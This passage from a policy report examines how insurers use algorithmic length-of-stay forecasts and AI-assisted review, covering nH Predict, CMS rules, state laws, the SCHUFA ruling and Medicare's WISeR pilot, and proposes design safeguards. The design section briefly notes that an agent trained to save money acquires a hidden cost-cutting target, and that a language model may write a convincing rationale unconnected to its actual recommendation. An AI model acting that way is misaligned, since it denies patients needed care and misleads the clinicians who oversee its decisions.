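With s = 8 and n = 6, the weight is 0.64. If the nurse recommends 40 hours, the person gets 0.64 × 40 + 0.36 × 30, or about 36. As long as the nurses' errors are unrelated to people's needs, the typical error falls to 4.8 hours, lower than with either method alone. A state could estimate n by having several nurses independently assess the same people. A ban on professional discretion removes the inconsistency, but it also prevents this kind of combination.

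### Which problems recur

An estimate becomes a firm limit when an organisation stops allowing exceptions to it. Idaho abolished the review that had raised 62 per cent of budgets. West Virginia also calculated budgets for disabled people, and participants alleged in a 2015 lawsuit that the state had begun routinely refusing requests for more than the calculated amount. A judge partly sided with them in September 2016, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. In each case, the important change was in how officials handled exceptions, which a test of the formula's accuracy would not have detected. Former naviHealth employees similarly say managers resisted extensions past the forecast date, though the company denies using the tool to refuse care.

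Secrecy also recurs across these programmes, often because a private company owns part of the method. Idaho at first called its formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU, and later could not use its chosen assessment because of the publisher's policy on the manual. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege similar secrecy around nH Predict reports.

In Idaho, the court learned about the 733 records and the gap around Caldwell because the participants' lawyers obtained the data behind the formula and questioned the analyst who had worked with it. The patients in Minnesota will not get the equivalent material under the current order, so if nobody finds similar faults in nH Predict, that will be weak evidence that it has none.

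Other features of the nH Predict dispute have no clear parallel in the older programmes. Idaho and Arkansas openly used a formula to set the limit, and the argument was over whether they were allowed to. UnitedHealth denies that the forecast decides coverage, so the patients still have to prove a link that Idaho's rules put in writing. The accounts of the older programmes also contain nothing like naviHealth's target of keeping average stays within 1 per cent of the forecast. A patient in a nursing facility may have only two days' notice, whereas Idaho's participants had 28 days to appeal against a budget for the coming year.

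### Fixed amounts as minimums

A fixed number can work reasonably well as a minimum. One of Milliman's guidelines allowed 24 hours in hospital after a normal birth, and the protests over it helped persuade Congress in 1996 to require at least two days, according to Medical Economics. Two days is no more tailored to a particular mother than one, but the likely mistakes are less serious. A mother who is ready sooner can leave if she and her doctor agree, and one who needs longer can still ask to stay. Insurers also have to treat everyone alike for those two days, without reviewing each case.

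Medicare's presumption for the first days of a nursing facility stay works in a similar way. In the log-normal example, only about 10 per cent of patients need less than eight days. Guaranteeing everyone eight days would add an average of 0.2 surplus days per patient even if nobody left early, and it would not deny anyone a day they needed. A longer guarantee is more expensive, so at some point examining the patient probably makes more sense.

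## Laws that separate a prediction from a decision

Idaho and Arkansas openly let a formula set the amount of care. Newer laws allow insurers to use forecasts but try to keep the coverage decision separate from them. American laws mostly do this by requiring an individual assessment and a clinician's review before a denial. The Court of Justice of the European Union has instead considered how heavily the decision-maker relies on the forecast.

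### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

The main federal rule was published in April 2023 (88 Fed. Reg. 22120) and has applied to coverage since January 2024. It amended 42 CFR 422.101, the regulation on basic benefits in private plans. The text in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*) requires a plan to apply Medicare's coverage criteria when it decides whether care is medically necessary. The plan must also consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. It may not deny basic benefits using criteria from outside the regulation.

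The regulation does not mention AI or algorithms, but it restricts their use indirectly, because a 17-day forecast is not one of Medicare's criteria. A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with supporting evidence from widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical research on the question at issue. A plan would struggle to justify a 17-day limit for broken hips this way, since most research on shorter stays compares whole insurance arrangements.

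CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to plans, applies the rule to length-of-stay forecasts. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" her care. The plan can end services only if she no longer meets the level-of-care requirements at that time, which it can establish only by "re-assessing the individual patient's condition" before it issues the termination notice. To end coverage on day 17 for the woman with the broken hip, the plan must reassess her by day 15.

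In the memo, CMS also writes that a plan cannot use AI to shift its published coverage criteria over time, because those criteria are fixed. In the log-normal example, retraining lowered the limit from 20.4 days to 15.6 without any change in what patients needed. A plan that used such a limit as a coverage criterion would violate both this part of the guidance and the ban on unpublished criteria.

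Plans may still review stays, a practice CMS (2023) defends in the preamble to the 2023 rule. The guidance also lets them use a forecast to plan discharges, which is the purpose naviHealth gave for nH Predict in a story carried by Medical Xpress (2023). If that description is accurate, naviHealth had little to change when the rule took effect. Most of the denials in the Minnesota lawsuit came before then.

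CMS has not specified whether the reviewer must see the patient or may rely on her records, or how recent the records must be. It also has not explained how much influence a forecast may have when it is not the only basis for a decision.

### The proposals that CMS dropped

In November 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, CMS (2024) proposed further rules for the 2026 plan year. Patil and Graham write in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that one rule would have prohibited plans from discriminating against enrollees when using AI. HCAM, an association of nursing facilities, told its members that the proposals also aimed to prevent automatic denials without an individual assessment.

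A less noticed CMS proposal might have mattered more for nH Predict. CMS had drafted a definition of "internal coverage criteria" for a separate collection of data from plans, covering any non-CMS policy, tool or guideline that a plan or its contractor used to decide medical necessity. A plan that used a length-of-stay forecast in such decisions could have had to report it. CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)* records that, after receiving comments, the agency removed the definition from the collection documents and referred readers to the proposed 2026 rule. In April 2025, CMS also put off the proposals on internal criteria, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025).

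The AI proposal also failed, and CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) lists it among three provisions that the agency would not finalise. According to the American Society of Hematology, CMS acknowledged "broad interest in regulation of AI" in the final rule and left open the possibility of later rules. National Law Review attributes the decision partly to President Trump's January 2025 executive order on deregulation.

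Patients probably lost less than the headlines suggested, because the agency had already required an individual reassessment in its 2024 memo and told plans to check new tools for bias. But in a memo an agency only explains how it reads its own regulation, and it can withdraw a memo much more easily than it can repeal a rule.

The 2026 rule made one useful change by confirming that a plan's decision counts as an appealable determination even if the plan makes it while the patient is receiving care. Patients could already appeal when a plan ended a nursing facility stay, so the change probably helps most with other decisions made during treatment.

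CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) no longer requires the committees that supervise each plan's review policies to include a health equity expert. Plans also no longer have to analyse each year how prior authorisation affects members with certain social risk factors, or publish the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026). APTA objects in *CMS Finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2026) that this further reduces already limited oversight. The analyses could have revealed higher denial rates among poorer members, for instance, but they would not have shown whether a forecast was the cause.

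The core of the 2023 rule remains in place. Neither CMS's summary of the 2027 rule nor KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026) lists any new restriction on algorithms in coverage decisions. During that rulemaking, CMS did ask for views on using AI to calculate its own payments to plans.

On 20 November 2026, CMS proposed rules for 2028. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that changes to quality ratings would cut payments to plans by more than $100 billion over a decade. The summary in *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (2026) mentions electronic prior authorisation but no limits on AI. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, and the final rule may differ.

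### Enforcement

CMS can warn a plan, require it to correct its practices, fine it, or stop it from enrolling new members. For 2024, the agency planned to audit plans covering about 88 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians would examine denied requests to check whether the plan had followed Medicare's criteria. The auditors would also check whether the plan had published any criteria of its own and used reviewers with suitable expertise.

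An audit like this can find patients who lost coverage while they still qualified, but it is less suited to finding out why. If a file contains a forecast, a therapist's note and a physician's signature, the auditor cannot tell from it whether the physician relied on the forecast or the note. And if a patient went home on the forecast date because everyone expected her to, the auditor has no denied request to examine.

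The rule also requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review every denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. That requirement was in force in June 2024, the month covered by the Inspector General's figures on admission requests. Plans reversed 95 per cent of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed, even though a clinician had already reviewed each one if the plans followed the rule. Some reversals may have resulted from new documents, but clinical review evidently did not prevent many denials that the plans later reversed.

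Reliance on dates does not seem to have disappeared either, since Acentra Health was still warning plans against it in 2026.

### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law of this kind. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not base its determination "solely on a group dataset". Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

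The phrase about group datasets directly addresses the step from a population to a person, but it is easy to satisfy. nH Predict uses the patient's own age, diagnosis and measured function, so its developer could say the forecast does not rest solely on a group dataset, even though those facts mainly serve to select or weight the past patients whose stays determine the forecast.

Other parts of SB 1120 may prove more useful. The state regulator may inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes. The law also prohibits software from harming patients "directly or indirectly". A regulator could try to apply this ban to a forecast that leads to more frequent reviews, even if a physician signs every denial, but the result would depend largely on how a court read "indirectly".

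Several states passed similar laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026. Maryland's closely resembles California's. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Nebraska prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for denying care. Texas goes further and bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

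The difference between "sole" and "partly" could decide a case. Suppose a medical director reads the therapist's notes, finds them inconclusive, and ends coverage because the forecast recovery period is over. In Nebraska, the insurer can argue that the notes were also part of the basis. In Texas, the patient has a much better argument, because the director would not have ended coverage without the forecast. But the Texas insurer can still say it used the forecast only to plan the discharge, and the patient would need evidence of what the director relied on.

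All these laws focus on denials, so insurers can generally still approve care automatically. This is sensible, since a wrong approval costs money but does not leave a patient without treatment. UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test, in which a model approved some requests and sent the rest to people, would probably have satisfied most of these laws. Human review in such a system is not independent, though, because the reviewer knows that the model did not approve any of the cases she sees.

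### The reach of state laws

These laws probably give little protection to the woman with the broken hip, because the preemption rule that ended most of the Minnesota patients' claims would also apply to these laws. A state could invoke the exception for licensing laws by making clinician review a condition of an insurer's licence, but that would be a very broad reading of the exception. A 60-year-old Californian with the same fracture and ordinary commercial insurance could rely on SB 1120. But if her employer paid its workers' claims itself, federal employee benefits law would usually override SB 1120.

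A separate dispute concerns whether the federal government should override state AI laws in general. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. The outcome matters to people with commercial insurance, but much less to Medicare Advantage members, whose plans already fall mainly under federal rules.

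### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the European Union's Court of Justice considered a case in which a German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, a prediction made by the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in outline but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

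The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, this rule would not cover SCHUFA's score, no matter how closely lenders followed it.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA if the agency had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

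naviHealth's position resembles SCHUFA's, with the insurer in the place of the lender. The comparison is only an illustration, because EU law does not govern Medicare and the ruling concerned credit. Under the American rules, the insurer's main defence is that a physician reviewed and signed the denial. Under the SCHUFA test, a signature would not settle the matter. A court would also ask whether the insurer's decisions depended strongly on the forecast, and if they did, naviHealth could be responsible for an automated decision even though it left the last step to someone else.

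Different evidence also matters under the two tests. In Minnesota, the magistrate judge exempted nH Predict's data and source code from disclosure, largely because the contract claims depend on who made the decisions. In the EU, a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice held in 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a company citing trade secrets must still give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

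The European rule permits automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards typically include the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which a length-of-stay forecast would need. An insurer could still respond to the ruling by adding a human reviewer, and a court would again have to find out what that reviewer does.

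### How a reviewer can comply and still follow the number

A rule against basing a decision on a forecast "alone" only weakly limits the forecast's influence. Suppose a reviewer gives a 17-day forecast nine-tenths of the weight and the patient's own records, which point to 27 days, one-tenth. She ends coverage after 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 27 = 18 days. The forecast was not the only basis for her decision, but because of it the patient gets nine fewer days than the records support.

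The federal guidance still forbids this result if the patient needs daily skilled care on day 19, because coverage can end only when she no longer meets the conditions. This requirement protects her better than the word "alone" does, and it applies even when no software is involved. An outside reviewer can check it from her records without knowing how the plan reached its decision, but only if she appeals or an auditor picks her case.

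Human review is hard to verify for a different reason. A plan can prove that a physician opened the file and signed the form, and perhaps how long the file was open, but not that the physician judged the case independently. The experiment with hospital clinicians suggests that a forecast could sway even a conscientious medical director who is free to ignore it.

These laws mostly do not cover the other ways a forecast can influence coverage. The federal guidance lets plans predict a length of stay and does not prohibit them from scheduling reviews around it. It also does not mention staff targets, so a plan could require staff to keep average stays within 1 per cent of the forecast while a physician decided every denial. The rules on denials do not apply when a family takes a patient home on the predicted date they were told in the first week.

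A test of reliance, like the one in *SCHUFA*, could cover some of these routes, but only with suitable data. Cases in which the patient still qualified for coverage are better evidence of reliance than frequent agreement between forecasts and decisions, because an accurate forecast would often agree with a careful reviewer who had never seen it. Suppose independent clinicians identify 200 otherwise similar patients who all still needed daily skilled care on day 17, half with a 17-day forecast and half with a 24-day forecast. If the plan had ended coverage for 30 patients in the first group and 5 in the second, the shorter forecast would account for about 25 of the 30 terminations, regardless of who signed the denials.

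Real patients with different forecasts usually differ in other ways, so a court would have to be cautious with such a comparison. A randomized trial would avoid that problem, but none of these laws requires an insurer to run one.

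## Designing AI systems that act on predictions

Without a new law, an insurer can change what its model predicts, when it reviews a patient's case or how it judges its reviewers. It faces the same choices when an AI agent does part of the reviewing. Such an agent is a language model that reads a patient's file, looks up the coverage rules and takes steps such as approving a request or asking for a missing document.

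### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubt that better design is enough. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future, where an organisation then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The definition excludes software that applies a written eligibility rule. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 possible examples and examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, loans and child protection.

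Several of the seven objections raised by Wang and colleagues apply directly to nursing stays. An accurate forecast may not show which action would help, the recorded outcome may not be what matters, and the people in the training data may differ from those the tool later scores. Wang and colleagues add that many events in a person's life are hard to predict by any method, that technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups, and that people change their behaviour to suit the model. They also object that a proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight cases they examined, and conclude that a system that acts on such predictions is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify it.

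"Against Predictive Optimization" covers eight tools chosen because their consequences are serious, and it draws its objections from past controversies, so the flaws may be less common in other systems. Its argument about the burden of proof is more persuasive, because an insurer holds the forecasts, the patients' files and the results of appeals, while the patients suing UnitedHealth have spent three years trying to obtain some of this material.

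It is unclear whether nH Predict fits the definition, because naviHealth has not said whether it uses machine learning and UnitedHealth denies that the forecast decides coverage. Wang and colleagues write that their critique applies more strongly to systems that match the definition more closely, so it would partly apply to a forecast that a physician weighs alongside other evidence.

### What a prediction is worth

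An agency also has to weigh prediction against other uses of the same money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need but can examine only some of the population. It can reach more of them either by improving its model or by examining more people. The paper's prediction-access ratio divides the gain from a small increase in examinations by the gain from a small improvement in the model. Examining more people is the better purchase if the cost of that increase, divided by the cost of the model improvement, is lower than this ratio.

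In the simplest version, outcomes and errors follow bell curves. The share of the neediest people whom the agency reaches is then

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here α is the share of people the agency can examine, β is the share it counts as neediest, and R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on a bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that a person's predicted and actual outcomes both fall beyond their cut-offs. The same formula works for log-normal outcomes.

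Suppose an insurer wants to identify, at admission, the 20 per cent of patients who will need care longest, so that a nurse can visit them early and plan support at home. Its model explains 36 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of needed days, the same share that the best model in Pavia explained for recorded stays. If the nurse visits the 20 per cent of patients with the longest forecasts, she reaches half of those who will need care longest. Visiting 30 per cent would raise this to 64 per cent. Improving the model until it explains 46 per cent of the variance, with no extra visits, would raise it only to 55 per cent. The extra visits would therefore reach nearly three times as many additional patients in this group as the better model would.

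Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in German records of 553,980 spells of unemployment. Their model explained only 15 per cent of the variance in how long people stayed out of work. About 15 per cent of spells lasted over a year, and to reach three-quarters of these, an agency would have had to examine about 40 per cent of jobseekers. Replacing the model with a simpler decision tree that fits on one page lowered the share reached by only 1 to 8 per cent.

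These results depend on the assumption that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a nurse's visit but not for a decision to end coverage, so the research supports using forecasts to direct attention and provides little evidence about using them to refuse care.

Sometimes it may be better not to score individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends a model by Shirali and colleagues that compares aid for selected individuals with aid for whole units, such as neighbourhoods. According to the paper, selecting individuals works better only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. If most of the patients who go home too weak to cope come from a few nursing facilities, an insurer with little money might do more good by paying for an extra therapist at each one.

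### Predict the need for care

ImpactPro, one of the eight tools that Wang and colleagues examined, comes from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth. It selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Costs were a poor measure of need, partly because less is spent on people who have less access to care. Recorded stays are a similarly flawed measure of need.

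For a coverage decision, a model should estimate the probability that a patient will meet Medicare's conditions on a given day, such as the day a termination notice would take effect. To train this model, an insurer could select 2,000 past patients and have two clinicians judge from the records whether each patient qualified on three different days. At 15 minutes each, these 12,000 judgements would take 3,000 hours, or a little under two years of one person's work. A language model could then label more records if it agreed with the clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Nobody could label the days after a patient left, so the prediction model would be least reliable for patients whose coverage ended early.

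The objection that predictions don't show what to do applies only partly to a model like this. Wang and colleagues discuss an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it does not affect the rain, so a weather forecast is all the person needs. Forecasting whether the woman with the broken hip will need daily skilled care on day 17 is fairly similar, because the law ties coverage to that need. But the model would still not show whether another week of therapy would help her.

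### Pass on the range of likely outcomes

A system that reports only "17 days" discards most of the information in the model's forecast. It could instead report the probability that the patient will still need care on each day. In the log-normal example, 81 per cent of patients still need care on day 10, 50 per cent on day 17 and 28 per cent on day 24. The system should also update these figures during the stay, since a patient who still needs care on day 17 has a 57 per cent chance of still needing it on day 24.

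The format matters even more when several agents work in sequence. If one agent writes "expected discharge: day 17" in a summary and another uses the summary to schedule reviews, the second cannot recover the range. Designers can avoid this by passing the daily probabilities as data and leaving any single date out of the summary. The scheduling step can then use its own weights for the harm of a missing day and a surplus one.

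There is little evidence that showing a range leads to better coverage decisions, and a busy coordinator may pick the middle of it. People may also be less sensitive to the details of a model's output than the experiments on clinicians suggest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions that found no systematic effect of arbitrary modelling choices on applicants' outcomes. The paper warns against treating this as an endorsement of human oversight in general, citing research by Green showing that organisations have repeatedly used oversight requirements to legitimise systems without fixing their problems.

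### Reassess when the evidence changes

Software could read each day's notes and alert a reviewer to relevant changes, such as the redness on the woman's heel or her first walk to the bathroom without help. If the same events triggered a review for every patient, those with short forecasts would no longer face more reviews than others. Reassessment can also make forecasts more accurate, as it did for the stroke patients.

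But more frequent reviews can be worse for patients. In the log-normal example, suppose reviewers catch everyone who has stopped needing care but, at each review, wrongly end coverage for 5 per cent of those who still qualify. With weekly reviews, about 11 per cent of patients lose coverage too early, and the others get an average of 3.5 days more than they need. With reviews every three days, that average falls to 1.5 days, but about 26 per cent of patients lose coverage too early.

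An insurer could reduce this problem by requiring a second clinician to agree before coverage ends. If the two made mistakes independently, the error rate per review would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of patients would lose coverage too early even with reviews every three days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because clinicians who read the same incomplete file will often make the same mistake.

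Reassessment does not remove the need for an early forecast, because families, for example, still need time to find a carer. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) is about the general problem that better information may arrive too late to be useful.

### Medicare's WISeR model

The most prominent public test of AI-assisted review, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers other kinds of care. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced the six-year programme, which began in traditional Medicare in January 2026. Doctors in six states must either request approval before providing certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service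 Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes the model as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

Private companies review the requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS invited them to use AI, but that a human clinician must review every denial. Little is public about the software. WISeR does not appear to rely on forecasts of recovery time, but it shows how AI-assisted review works under real deadlines and financial incentives.

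Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University have published the first measured results of Medicare's prior-authorization pilot. They used health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15 per cent fewer epidural steroid injections than trends elsewhere would suggest, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed in the second three months.

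Levin-Scherz (2026) gives the underlying changes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* and notes that the records are not limited to Medicare patients.

| Services | Change in the six WISeR states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

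The last row is a useful check, because review could not have directly reduced services that nobody reviewed. Since those services did not change significantly, Levin-Scherz concludes that prior authorisation drove the drop in the others. This is probably right, but the unreviewed services still fell by about 7 per cent relative to other states. That fall could be due to chance, or some of the decline in the reviewed services could have another cause.

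Neprash says the study cannot yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". CMS considers the listed services prone to overuse, so some of the decline probably spared patients treatment that would not have helped them.

### Let software approve but not refuse

Since wrong refusals are worse for patients than wrong approvals, designers can limit software to approving a request or passing it to a clinician. They can enforce this through an AI agent's permissions, so that only a clinician's login can record a denial. The clinician should record her own judgement before she sees any recommendation from the agent.

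On day 15, for example, an agent might find notes of daily therapy and skilled observation of the woman's heel, and approve three more days. If it found no such notes, it would ask the facility for them, and if those did not settle the matter, it would send the file to a clinician.

Automatic approval can save a lot of staff time. Suppose an agent approves 700 of 1,000 requests for more days, and 2 per cent of these approvals are wrong. If each wrong approval lasts three days, the insurer pays for 42 unneeded days. If a human review takes 20 minutes, the agent saves clinicians 233 hours, or about five and a half hours for each unneeded day. An insurer can raise or lower the share of automatic approvals until the time saved seems worth the cost of the unneeded days.

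Early figures from WISeR suggest that making initial refusals final could block many requests that human reviewers would approve. A *Washington Post* analysis of requests in Texas, cited by the sleep medicine association AASM, found that 62 per cent were approved at first and 84 per cent after human review, so people approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not got through initially. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve everything until it was, according to EFF, the digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records. Approving everything would have defeated the purpose of review for a time, but it was much safer than using unfinished software to refuse requests or leaving them unanswered.

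Denials can rise even with automatic approval, as they did in UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test. To keep reviewers from treating every case they see as suspect, an insurer could also send them unmarked, randomly chosen cases that the software would have approved. Adding 50 such cases to the 300 in the example would add about 17 hours of review.

### Keep savings and forecasts out of targets

WISeR pays its contractors a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn nothing for an approval. A contractor loses its payment for a denial if the patient overturns it on appeal. CMS also reduces payment for a low quality score, but EFF reports that the reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent.

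These safeguards leave much of the incentive in place. Suppose an uncontested denial is worth $100 to a contractor. The Inspector General found that patients appealed 18 per cent of skilled nursing denials and won 95 per cent of those appeals. If the same rates applied to wrong denials, the contractor would keep an average of $83 from each one, or $75 after a 10 per cent reduction for poor quality.

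There is no proof that contractors have denied care for this reason. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF, but CMS had chosen the services under review because it suspected they were overused. CMS can also do more than adjust the payment rate. For example, it threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer after the company missed the deadline for its online portal. Still, CMS already has a more neutral way to pay, since it reimburses the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

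For nursing stays, an insurer could drop targets like naviHealth's 1 per cent margin and judge coordinators on how promptly they decide and how often independent clinicians disagree with them. Approving too much care should count as a mistake, as should approving too little, or coordinators could do well by approving everything. The insurer could still compare average stays between facilities and investigate those that keep patients unusually long. It would lose an inexpensive monthly measure of each coordinator's work, and some unnecessary stays would probably last longer.

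Developers can also give an agent a target through how they build it, even if its instructions never mention one. They do so if they reward it during training for saving money, or if they choose between two versions by checking which one's decisions stay closer to the forecast. Such a target could have a larger effect than one set for staff because the agent may handle thousands of cases and has no professional licence to lose.

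### Have outsiders check a random sample

The results published so far cannshow how many of WISeR's denials were wrong. EFF's records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in three months. Having independent clinicians review a random 400 of those denials would do much more to answer Neprash's question than counting procedures for another year.

The insurer should also have clinicians check automatic approvals, and a modest random sample can be enough. If they review 300 approvals and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. The insurer should repeat the check whenever it changes the agent's model or instructions, because either change can alter decisions in unintended ways.

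Developers' own tests are no substitute for this. Wang and colleagues cite a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it, but after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an outside study measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling that version.

An insurer can also measure a forecast's influence on an agent directly, which is much harder with a physician. It could run the agent on 1,000 old files with a 17-day forecast, then on the same files with a 24-day forecast. An agent's answers can vary between identical runs, so the insurer should first run it twice with the same forecast. If 2 per cent of the decisions differ between identical runs and 8 per cent differ when the forecast changes, the forecast is probably affecting about 6 per cent of them. An agent that only checks Medicare's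 conditions should show no such effect.

These tests would show whether an agent makes mistakes, but the insurer also needs to know how the whole arrangement affects patients. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a post about a working paper, criticises the habit of judging such systems by predictive accuracy alone. An accurate agent could still harm patients if, for instance, the facility's nurses spent an hour a day answering its requests for documents.

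### Give reasons that a patient can contest

A letter that refers only to similar patients is hard to contest. If the letter instead states that the woman no longer needs skilled observation because no note since day 12 mentions a complication, her nurse can respond with the note about her heel.

An agent could prepare the reasons for a coverage decision by going through Medicare's conditions one at a time and quoting the relevant passage from the chart, with its date. A separate program can then check that each passage appears in the chart. If the chart has no evidence on a condition, the agent should ask for it before a clinician considers a denial. A language model can write a convincing explanation that had no bearing on its recommendation, so the clinician has to check whether the quoted evidence alone would justify ending coverage.

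During the WISeR launch, CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters, Hanson reports. In a survey described by Senator Cantwell's office, hospitals in Washington state, where Virtix reviews requests, said that denials often lacked a clear rationale and did not match clinical criteria. Only the employee who had submitted a request could see updates on it, so a case could stall when that person was away. Hospitals have a reason to complain about reviews that reduce their income, but CMS can easily check for blank or incomplete letters.

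Automated decisions can do serious harm when people have no recourse. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and some ended up with enormous debts. Wang and colleagues use the case to support their argument that giving people a proper chance to contest decisions reduces the efficiency gained by automating them.

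Language models may weaken that argument by making it easier to argue a case. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) had three commercial models write requests to insurers for 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. All three scored above 97 per cent on average, and the study detected no invented clinical facts. The letters lacked several kinds of administrative information that the models would have needed from other systems. The scores suggest that a nurse could use a model to produce a decent first draft of an appeal in ten minutes, though they do not prove that an insurer would approve the request.

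There seem to be few published results on how well insurers' own AI agents perform. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more transparency about how such tools approve or deny claims.

### Limited money and slow decisions

The strongest objection to these requirements is that they cost money that could pay for care. WISeR's supporters can point to a 15 to 20 per cent fall in services that Medicare suspects are wasteful. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorisation could steer patients away from unnecessary treatments, though it could also delay necessary ones. If software approved everything it could not reject with high confidence, some of these savings would disappear.

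WISeR reduced spending under rules that already require a clinician to review each denial. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system, and some of the drop may come from doctors no longer requesting doubtful procedures. Review can therefore reduce spending without giving software the power to deny coverage, although nobody knows how much the software influenced the clinicians who signed the denials.

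A rule that lets software approve care but not deny it works less well when a programme has a fixed budget. Medicare covers every day on which a patient meets its conditions, so approving one patient's stay does not use up another's. If a state has a set number of home-care hours to distribute, generous approvals early in the year could leave none for people who apply later. The state then has to rank people, and a prediction may help. The state should still examine each person before taking away hours they already have.

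Human reviewers are also slow and inconsistent. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Contractors are supposed to respond within 72 hours, but EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. The contractors mostly blamed the rushed start, and Hanson notes that CMS's letters to them do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026), in a paper for a medical informatics policy summit, write that delays like these contribute to patients' decline and raise the total cost of care. They want AI to help clinicians prepare requests, and never to be the sole basis for a denial.

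Automatic approval shortens the wait for straightforward cases and leaves clinicians more time for the others. Insurers could also treat a request as approved if they miss the deadline. Continued stays already work roughly this way, because coverage lasts until the plan gives notice. Under this rule, WISeR would have approved many of the 459 cases awaiting a decision letter from the New Jersey contractor in February, including some that did not qualify. The contractor earns nothing from approvals, so it would also have had a good reason to hire more reviewers.

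Reviewing fewer services would save even more time. Undark (2026) reports that private insurers have promised to require prior authorisation for fewer services.

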